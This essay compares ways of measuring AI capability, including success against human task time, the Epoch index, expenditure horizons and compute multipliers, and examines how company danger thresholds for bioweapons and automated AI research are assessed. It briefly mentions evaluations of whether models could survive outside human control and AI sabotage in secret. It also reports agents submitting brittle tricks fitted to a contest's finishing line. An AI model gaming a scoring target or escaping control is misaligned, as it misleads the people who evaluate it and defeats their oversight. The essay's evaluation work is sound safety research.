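The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Mertens and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only language model would save a worker on each of 18,786 tasks, and kept the 11,768 where it expected a saving of at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of up to about 150 words for each task, with all the necessary information included. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios, such as these:

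| Human time | Scenario |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Write three separate restaurant bills for a party of five, with a happy-hour discount and two tax rates |
| 30 minutes | Plan a tutorial for a student whose essay is due tomorrow |
| 4 hours | Prepare a 10–12 slide status presentation for a software project that is running late |
| 1 week | Design a nine-month leadership program for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees |

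Five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered each scenario, all with the same prompt and a 700-word limit. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then estimated how long the task takes and rated each answer from 1 to 9, without being told that an AI had written it. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as success. They discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, mostly because of careless or contradictory responses, and ended up with 60,845 ratings.

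### How much success falls with human time

Mertens and colleagues fitted one curve to all the ratings:

log odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ T

Here T is the human time in minutes. Each tenfold increase in T lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, which multiplies the odds by 0.76. If the chance of success is 60%, a tenfold increase in T lowers the odds from 1.5 to 1.14, which is a 53.4% chance. On this curve, a five-minute task has a 70% chance of success and a 40-hour task has a 53% chance.

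METR's tasks give a much steeper curve. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, the log-odds fall by about 0.6 on average each time the human time doubles. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so they fall by about 2. Mertens and colleagues got a smaller figure, 1.08, when they analysed METR's data themselves, perhaps because a single curve for weak and strong models together is flatter than the curve for any one of them. Starting from 60%, the three slopes give:

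| Tasks and source of the slope | Change in log-odds per tenfold increase | Success after the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, Mertens and colleagues | −0.27 | 53% |
| METR's tasks, Mertens and colleagues | −1.08 | 34% |
| METR's tasks, METR's average | −2.0 | 17% |

METR considers the link with human time too weak for a time horizon to make sense if, for most models, the log-odds of success fall by less than 0.25 each time the human time doubles. It leaves such benchmarks out of its main analysis. On the office tasks, the log-odds fall by about 0.08 per doubling.

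Time horizons calculated for these tasks give strange results. Mertens and colleagues found that, among the leading models, the length of task a model could do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, or grew roughly twentyfold in a year. That is faster than on METR's chart, yet the chance of success on any given task rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Because success depends so little on task length, a small improvement moves the horizon a long way, as it does on the flat stretch of METR's own scale. For the same reason, a model that succeeds on 80% of five-minute tasks would still succeed on 50% of tasks that take a person more than a working year. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report success rates.

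The study calls the two patterns waves and tides. In a wave, the curve is steep, and a modest improvement can take AI from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a tide, the curve is flat, and success rises gradually on short and long tasks alike. The models in the study are now more than a year old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The slope may have changed less, since it was almost the same for leading models from 2023–24 (−0.27) and from 2025 (−0.28).

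### Differences between kinds of work

Mertens and colleagues also fitted separate curves for 22 job families. Eleven had a statistically significant downward slope and eleven had none. These five show the range:

| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Slope per tenfold increase (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | −0.39 (0.11) |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | −0.29 (0.06) |
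| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | −0.14 (0.07) |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | −0.06 (0.07) |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | +0.07 (0.20) |

A slope that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The healthcare estimate is close to zero and based on thousands of ratings, so human time probably matters very little there. The legal estimate is based on 600 ratings, too few to rule out a slope as steep as the one for computing jobs.

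The computing jobs are the most informative because they are closest to METR's own subject. Even for these jobs, a tenfold increase in human time lowers a 60% success rate by only about 7 percentage points. If the slope were flat only because office work differs from software work, success on the computing jobs should have fallen more steeply, closer to the pattern in METR's tasks. How Mertens and colleagues set, timed or scored the tasks probably matters too.

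### Could the method have flattened the slope?

The tasks in METR's suite that take people only a few seconds explain little of its steeper curve. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope hardly changed, from −1.08 to −0.99. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* tried something similar and found that success fell by 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of human time. Success on METR's software tasks therefore falls more when human time doubles than success on the office tasks does when human time increases tenfold.

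Errors in the workers' time estimates are a more serious possibility. Such errors flatten the slope by mixing short tasks in with long ones. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by assuming a true slope of −1.08 and adding random errors to the durations. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when half of the estimates were wrong by more than a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible.

That test is too easy to pass, though. The simulation treats the reported durations as correct and adds errors to them, but they already contain whatever errors the workers made. Errors have to make up about three quarters of the variation in the recorded durations, on a logarithmic scale, to cut a slope to a quarter of its true size. The middle 80% of the reported durations run from half an hour to 25 hours, and a median error of roughly a factor of 2.4 would account for three quarters of that spread. Errors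 of that size are believable when people are guessing from a short description. Even on METR's tasks, where professionals worked against a clock, one person's time commonly differed from another's by about as much.

But if errors explained the whole difference from METR's slope, the true durations of those tasks would differ by a factor of only 7, not 50. That is hard to believe, since the list includes both restaurant bills and leadership programs. Errors could explain a good part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

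The selection of tasks may also help explain the weak link between human time and AI success. GPT-4 was used to select tasks on which it rated a language model as able to save at least 10% of the time, and nobody tested the other 7,000. If the long tasks among those 7,000 were especially hard for AI, human time would predict success less well in the selected tasks than across all of them. This effect may be modest because the 10% threshold is low, but measuring it would require testing the rejected tasks.

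The format of the scenarios seems more important. GPT-5 rejected any scenario that needed outside information or an action in the world, so the models never had to open a file, use a program or talk to a colleague. A person who spends a week on a leadership program might interview managers and negotiate with the union. The model only had to "describe your program design and evaluation approach" in 700 words. The workers may therefore have been timing a much bigger job than the one they graded. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the format leaves out interaction with files and people, but argue that the word limit should, if anything, have hurt the models on long tasks and made the slope steeper. That holds if the raters marked answers down for what was missing, but not if they accepted a good outline as finished work.

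Finally, raters judged success, with no automatic check. A rater can check a restaurant bill line by line, and one caught a model charging $6 for a half portion of calamari that should have cost $3, but nobody can tell from a page of text whether a leadership program will produce good supervisors. If raters miss more of the faults in longer tasks, the measured slope will be too flat. A stricter pass mark might have exposed some of these missed faults, but when Mertens and colleagues counted only a 9 as success, the slope was slightly flatter still, at −0.21. So lenient marking near the pass mark is not the main explanation, though there may still be faults that no rater could see.

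MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view*, which announced the results, mentions that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That is hard to reconcile with a 60% success rate unless writing an acceptable answer is much easier than delivering a finished project. The flat slope is therefore best read as a result about written answers. These still make up a lot of what people ask AI for, including some requests they might make with harmful intent.

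### Earlier evidence from other kinds of task

METR found in 2025 that human time works better as a measure in some fields than in others. In July, it estimated time horizons from published scores on nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where the AI has to click through programs and websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubled at a similar rate, so METR described these abilities as about two years behind.

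The exact size of that gap is uncertain because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks that the AI carries out from images of the screen. METR could not measure how success changed with human time, so it assumed the same slope as on its own tasks. A different slope would give a different horizon. But people do many of these tasks in a few minutes, and models that could handle an hour of programming often failed at them.

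On questions about videos, AI accuracy fell only slowly as the videos got longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that the score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. Long videos might contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR also tested another model on 3,000 questions for which it knew how much footage contained the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the score by about 0.9 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. However, a person can skip ahead in a video, so its length isn't a reliable substitute for the time a person needs to answer questions about it.

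The most puzzling case is SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of real freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid. METR reports that the success of OpenAI's model o1 was not significantly related to a job's price, even though price should be a fair guide to the hours a job takes. Prices also reflect urgency and bargaining, which would weaken the link between price and hours. Kwa, who had expected price to work reasonably well, wrote in his January note for METR that he still didn't know why it failed.

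More recent figures suggest that horizons can differ widely even within AI research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI use inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

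### Why human time works as a measure in some fields

The most common explanation for why AI fails more often on tasks that take humans longer is that those tasks have more steps that depend on one another. If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. When longer tasks have more such steps, the time a human needs is a good guide to how hard the task is for AI. Programming is often like this, since one wrong line can stop the whole program from working. A plan for a leadership course also has many parts, but a weak budget section doesn't make the training schedule wrong.

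Mertens and colleagues express this in a formula. They suppose that a task has N critical steps, and that N grows with human time as

N = N₀ · T^γ

A model succeeds if it gets through all N critical steps without a fatal error. The number it can get through varies between attempts, and σ measures that variation. The slope of the success curve is −γ/σ. Suppose σ is the same for both kinds of work and the number of critical steps in METR's tasks is proportional to human time, so that γ = 1. A slope a quarter as steep for office tasks would then mean that their γ is 0.25, so an office task that takes a human ten times as long would have only 1.8 times as many critical steps.

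This explanation is possible but untested, because Mertens and colleagues did not count steps. The slope gives only the ratio of γ to σ, so a flat curve could also mean that the models perform very unevenly. The video results fit the explanation, however. A question about an hour-long film usually needs no more reasoning steps than one about a short clip, and METR suspects that this is why length mattered so little.

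Tasks that are quick for people can also be hard for AI because they depend on perception. People find a button on a screen without effort, so the time they take doesn't show how difficult this is for a model. OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR adds that this may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where models could read the text behind the web pages. In his note, Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

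A task that takes people a long time can also be easy for a model that already knows the answer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, criticised METR's measure as arbitrary and pointed out that its chart listed counting the words in a passage as a 2-minute task and finding a fact on the web as an 11-minute one. Most of those 11 minutes go on searching, which a model can skip if it learned the fact in training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, METR found that human time predicted the success of an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, fairly well but hardly predicted that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Recall may explain the difference, but so may faulty questions.

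### Ruling out danger because a task takes people weeks

Evaluators have used human time in safety assessments. In November 2025, METR examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It assessed whether OpenAI's models might, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or survive on their own outside human control. METR extrapolated the fastest plausible growth to get a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and judged that most reasonable methods would give estimates below 20 hours. It considered even 20 hours too low for either danger.

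Besides citing the time horizon, METR argued that agents do worse in messy real situations than on benchmarks. It noted that models able to solve hour-long coding tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Both dangers would also require long chains of dependent work, where human time is most likely to predict difficulty. METR said its conclusion would not hold if an unexpected breakthrough broke the trend.

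The same reasoning is much weaker for other dangers. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of four hours, and a harmful project takes a skilled person four weeks, or 160 working hours. The AI's chance of completing the project is about 4% with METR's average slope, but about 39% with the slope for office tasks. An evaluator who says "this would take people weeks, so the AI can't do it" is assuming the steeper slope, even if no one has measured the slope for that kind of work.

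A safety case that uses human time therefore needs evidence from tasks that resemble the harmful one, including some that take people a long time. If the AI's success falls steeply as those tasks get longer, the evaluator has some grounds for concluding that it can't do the longest ones. If its success hardly falls, a long human time is no reason to expect the AI to fail, and the evaluator has to test the dangerous kind of work directly. The tests also have to require the finished result, because a model that can describe a four-week project in 700 words may be unable to carry it out. The description may still be enough for someone who already has the skills and equipment.

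## Capability scales that leave out human time

Testing each dangerous kind of work separately requires no assumptions about human time, but it can't show whether AI progress is speeding up or how a new model compares with an older one that took different tests. Researchers have proposed scales that could do this without relying on human time. One uses only AI test results. Another compares how much money people and AI need to get the same result, and a third compares how much computing power they need.

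### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers and researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of ability. Two weak models may both score 0% on very hard mathematics problems even if one is far better than the other, and strong models all score close to 100% on easy tests.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one long scale. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

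score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the same logistic function as in METR's formula. C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot. The method is a relative of item-response theory, but it uses a model's average score on each benchmark, where Nguyen and Fithian used results on single tasks.

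Suppose two systems take two benchmarks:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| System X | 73% | 12% |
| System Y | 95% | 88% |

In log-odds, X and Y score 1 and 3 on benchmark A, and −2 and 2 on benchmark B. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so A's difficulty can be set to 0 and its steepness to 1, which gives X a capability of 1 and Y a capability of 3. Their scores are 4 apart on B but only 2 apart on A, so B is twice as steep. Their B scores are also equally far above and below 50%, so B's difficulty is halfway between their capabilities, at 2. A third system that took only B and scored 50% would have a capability of 2, and could be compared with a fourth that took only A.

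Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores and no human working times. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI warns that the absolute values are meaningless by themselves.

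The formula assumes that a single number can describe ability, an idea familiar from human testing. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test. IQ tests make sense for people because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers can use AI results to check whether the same is true of AI. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average, though Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

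Those exceptions matter for safety because a highly specialised model may get a low index score while being very capable in its own field. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a particular dangerous skill. Epoch AI now also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

People still choose the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. If models had an ability that nobody had thought to test, the index would miss it, whatever statistical method was used.

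### Measuring the pace of progress

The index has become a way to measure how fast AI is improving. METR used Anthropic's private version to investigate how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Cotra took the findings to mean Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. So a number with no human meaning can be evidence about whether a capability threshold has been crossed, at least when the threshold concerns the speed of progress.

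Outsiders can't easily check that number. *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation, says Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its results are not directly comparable to the public index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

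A deeper objection is that any statement of the form "1.9 times as fast" requires each point on the scale to stand for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. A point on the index is a fixed change in log-odds on any given benchmark, so going from 12% to 50% on benchmark B counts as the same amount of progress as going from 50% to 88%. The second step may be worth more to someone who needs a reliable assistant, while the first may be worth more to an attacker who can keep retrying. This objection doesn't affect the order of the models, but it may invalidate the ratio of two speeds.

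Even the order of models is uncertain when their scores are close. In a table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9 (range 146.6 to 152.6), almost the same as GPT-5. Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

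### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed comparing people and AI agents by how much they achieve for the money spent. The method needs a problem with a measurable result, such as making a program run faster. Researchers plot how much people improve the result for each amount they spend, then do the same for an agent, counting the cost of running it and of its experiments. METR expects the agent to gain quickly and then level off while people keep making progress. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross.

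For example, suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 but then finds no more. The agent gets more done with any budget between $500 and $2,500. Above $2,500, people get more done, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $2,500.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records, which had taken about 140 hours and improved the time by 9.8% in total. It settled on 16 hours for each 1% improvement, assumed a wage of $150 an hour, and rounded the result to $2,500 per 1%. That figure is very rough, and it leaves out time spent thinking about the contest in general, which one of the two estimated at about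 500 hours over a year.

Six models then started from a record of about 86 seconds, each spending up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 improved the record the most, by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of those gains, because some of the changes were brittle tricks fitted to the exact finishing line. METR thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments. These results are preliminary, and newer models have since overtaken all six.

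The assumed cost of human work makes a large difference:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When the human cost rises tenfold, Opus 4.8's horizon rises 120-fold. At the lowest cost, the ranking of the two models reverses. The agents' actual improvements are the same in every row.

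Unlike the time horizon, the expenditure horizon uses the whole curve and compares people and AI on the same budget. It also doesn't assume that the time a task takes people tracks its difficulty for AI, because METR measures both people and agents on the same problem and uses the human results only as a reference point.

But that holds only for one problem at a time. Anyone who concludes that Opus 4.8 can replace $3,300 of expert labour on a different problem is again assuming that an agent's human equivalent is stable from task to task, now measured in money instead of time. METR explains in a later note on ways to measure agents that human-based measures are attractive partly because they could predict an agent's performance on a new task without a test, if that assumption were true. The previous evidence on office work and computer use gives little reason to expect such stability.

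The measure also stops working once agents do better than people at every budget, because the curves then never cross and there is no horizon to report. METR notes that one can still compare what people and agents spend to reach the same score.

### Comparing researchers by the computing they use

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, make the same kind of comparison using computing power instead of money. They want to measure research taste, meaning the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret results, though their test covers only the last two. An AI that designs better experiments needs fewer of them, which matters because computing power can limit the speed of AI research.

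The test has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test acts as a researcher and describes experiments in words. A separate AI, the same one every time, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (a chip for AI computing) and reports the results. The researcher can use 40 hours of computing in all. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, to do the same job with the same AI coder, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

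They then calculate a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needs to reach a score / computing the model needs to reach it

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert used all 40 hours and the model reached the same score in 20, the multiplier is 2. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, so an expert needed about three hours to match its 40-hour result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

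The multiplier doesn't include human working time, and Jaffe and Sherburn have made the scale partly independent of people. They compare old models with GPT-4 and new ones with Opus 5.0, then chain the ratios together. People are mainly needed to set which point on the scale counts as 1.

The multiplier still depends on the choice of tasks, the budget, the AI coder and the skill of the experts. Multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so "2.3 times as good as an expert" is an average of very unequal results. A high multiplier also doesn't show that a model has an expert's habits. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two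 models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

Lewis's objection has some force here. Since December 2025 the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. But when Jaffe and Sherburn ignored compute and compared final scores from the same runs with the expert's, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two results probably differ because the last part of an attempt often brings only small gains, so a slightly better model can reach the expert's final score much sooner. Time horizons grow quickly on office tasks for much the same reason.

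### What a week of work can tell a regulator

A measure such as "a week of expert work" seems to apply even to projects that no model has been tested on. Someone who knows that a harmful project would take a skilled person a month can compare that with a model's time horizon, and a regulator can write the threshold down years ahead. None of these other scales allows this, because a value such as 160 on an index can't be compared with the project. But the comparison with human time will mislead if the project resembles the office tasks.

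For some purposes, a regulator or developer doesn't need to compare AI capabilities with human working time. A limit can simply mark a point at which to stop and check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Setting these limits doesn't require converting loss into hours of human work. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't account for what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. A model could become much more dangerous while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

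Ho and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both by translating capability back into human time:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, this gives about three hours, close to METR's own estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes. Across models, capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Some of that agreement is expected because both numbers rise with a model's release date.

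The translation assumes nothing about AI minds when it describes how past models did on METR's tasks, but problems arise when people use it to forecast. Ho and colleagues projected a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028 and converted it into a horizon of 17 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The figures roughly agree only if a week means all 168 hours and the score is closer to 4.5. A reader who took the 17 weeks to be working weeks would greatly underestimate the amount of work. The calculation also extends well beyond the tasks that METR had timed.

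When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, but this relationship may also change over time. A similar relationship has already changed in TasteVal. Before December 2025, a gain of 5 index points went with a rise of about 25% in the compute multiplier, and since then it has gone with more than a doubling.

Converting the index into hours brings the assumption back as soon as anyone applies the hours to work that METR hasn't tested. Converting it into benchmark scores is safer. Epoch AI publishes curves that show what a model with a given index value should score on each benchmark. A regulator could, for example, set a threshold at the index value where models solve half of a set of realistic computer break-ins. That threshold wouldn't depend on human time, but somebody would first have to build the break-in tests and run enough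 models on them to draw the curve, then do the same for every other danger on the regulator's list.

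## Danger thresholds defined by comparison with novices and experts

AI companies usually define their capability thresholds by describing a person rather than by setting a value on an index. The person may be a novice whom the model could help to build a weapon, an expert whose knowledge it could replace, or a researcher whose job it could do. Such a threshold is easy to picture, and a company can write it years before any model comes close. Deciding whether a model has crossed it is harder, because a model can have some of an expert's abilities without the others.

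### How the companies word their thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 lists the abilities that Anthropic thinks call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI still used these levels in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

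| Company | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds"; at a higher level, models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind new weapons | Models that can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or a doubling of the pace of AI progress |
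| OpenAI (High) | Models that help a novice, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", to create known threats | Models as useful as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| Google DeepMind | Models that help people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Models that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

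Some of these comparisons are quite precise. Anthropic asks whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use a model to manage without recruiting a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. The same team must be unable to do this with only the AI models of 2023. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Other wording is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a reader can't tell whether a model must enable one novice in 10,000 or all of them.

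To get from test results to one of these thresholds, evaluators may rely on three premises that come from experience with people:

- Abilities come in the bundles found in trained people, so a model that knows what a virologist knows can also do what a virologist does, and a model that lacks part of the bundle is much less dangerous.
- A high exam score implies practical skill.
- Danger begins when a model can fill a whole human role.

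Companies can also word a threshold without describing a person. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity includes automating attacks from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by AI systems depends on how heavily people rely on a system, what it can access, and how well it can act alone and in secret. This is harder in biology, where somebody usually has to do the laboratory work.

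### A virology exam and a laboratory trial

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) compares models with expert virologists. Its 322 questions, with text and images, cover practical problems that people mostly learn to solve by working in a laboratory. The experts could use the internet and averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts in their own areas.

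o3 outscored nearly all of the virologists, who averaged 22.1% on the exam, but this doesn't show that it is better at practical virology. The virologists do experiments for a living and have skills that the exam doesn't measure, such as steady hands and the habit of noticing when a culture looks wrong. In people, those skills usually come with the knowledge, because both come from years in a laboratory. A model gets the knowledge from text and images alone, so a high score doesn't imply the same practical skills.

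The exam's writers also do part of the task for the model. To write a question about a failed experiment, someone must first notice that it failed and decide which details matter. A novice in the lab has to do both without help, then ask the right question and carry out the answer by hand.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how access to AI models affects novices' laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. The participants then attempted a set of tasks in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues had registered in advance what they would measure, so they could not choose the most striking result afterwards.

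About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even that could have been chance (p = 0.059). Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

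So few people finished that the trial can't rule out an important effect. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the completion rate about three times in four. The interval for success on a typical task also includes a 2.6-fold increase, which would matter a lot if the task were part of making a weapon. The models are also now more than a year old. The trial is evidence that a model's high exam score did not lead to a large gain for its users in mid-2025, but it doesn't show that today's models give novices no help.

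It also shows why OpenAI's wording needs a number. A few novices completed the core tasks with only the internet, so "enables novices" has to mean that more novices succeed with the model than would have without it, not just that some do. Somebody has to decide how many more is too many. Completing these tasks is still a long way from making a weapon, so even with an exact rate, evaluators would still have to judge the remaining steps.

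### When people are the right measure

The obvious defence of Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology thresholds is that people carry out misuse. If the fear is that someone with a science degree will make a weapon with a model's help, the useful measurement is uplift, or how much further such people get with the model than without it. This is a proper human reference point. A well-run trial would measure uplift accurately whether the model understands virology or merely repeats what it has read.

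But trials of this kind are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the last participant left the laboratory, and by then developers had released newer models. A developer that wants to release a model next month will rely mainly on tests of the model alone. The defence does not apply to those tests, because the developer is inferring what people could do from what the model can do.

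The consequences of a mistaken inference depend on whether it overstates or understates the danger. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower biology threshold, which covers known weapons. If that judgement relied too much on exam scores, the result is some unnecessary safeguards, including refusals that annoy honest biologists. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. If that judgement was wrong, a dangerous model would have weaker safeguards than it needs. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the November decision but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

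The idea that abilities come in bundles is most dangerous in this second kind of judgement. Suppose a model designs experiments as well as a world-leading specialist but gives poor advice on handling equipment. An evaluator comparing the two may conclude from this weakness that the model can't take the specialist's place. But the team in Anthropic's scenario already has people with recent PhDs, who know how to handle equipment, so the model only has to supply what the team lacks.

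Anthropic's threshold refers to what a team could accomplish using the model. An evaluator makes a humanlike assumption by testing instead whether the model is as good as a specialist, which is an easier question to answer. To follow Anthropic's wording, the evaluator would give the model to a team of the kind described, assign harmless projects that need the same skills as the dangerous work, and see which problems the team still can't solve. That would cost far more than an exam, and few people have the necessary background to take part.

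The defence also doesn't cover an AI that does the work itself. Automated AI research can become dangerous even if nobody misuses the model. Anthropic worries that faster progress could bring all the other dangers before anyone has prepared for them. Its threshold for automated AI research uses people only to measure how much work the AI can do.

### Parts of a researcher's job

AI agents already do a lot of AI research, but they are much better at some parts of it than others. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

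Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the gap partly reflects their choices. For example, they may give agents routine monitoring but difficult serving code. Even so, a single average would hide information that a project planner needs. The two rates average 52%, but if the two outcomes were independent, a project that needs one task of each kind would succeed without help only about one time in five (0.79 × 0.25 ≈ 0.20). OpenAI's comparison with a mid-career engineer includes no rule for combining a high score on one duty with a low score on another. Managers hiring engineers seldom face this problem, because people who do one of these tasks well can usually learn to do the other.

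Epoch AI, the organisation behind the capabilities index, tested AI models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they use for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. At 65%, a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

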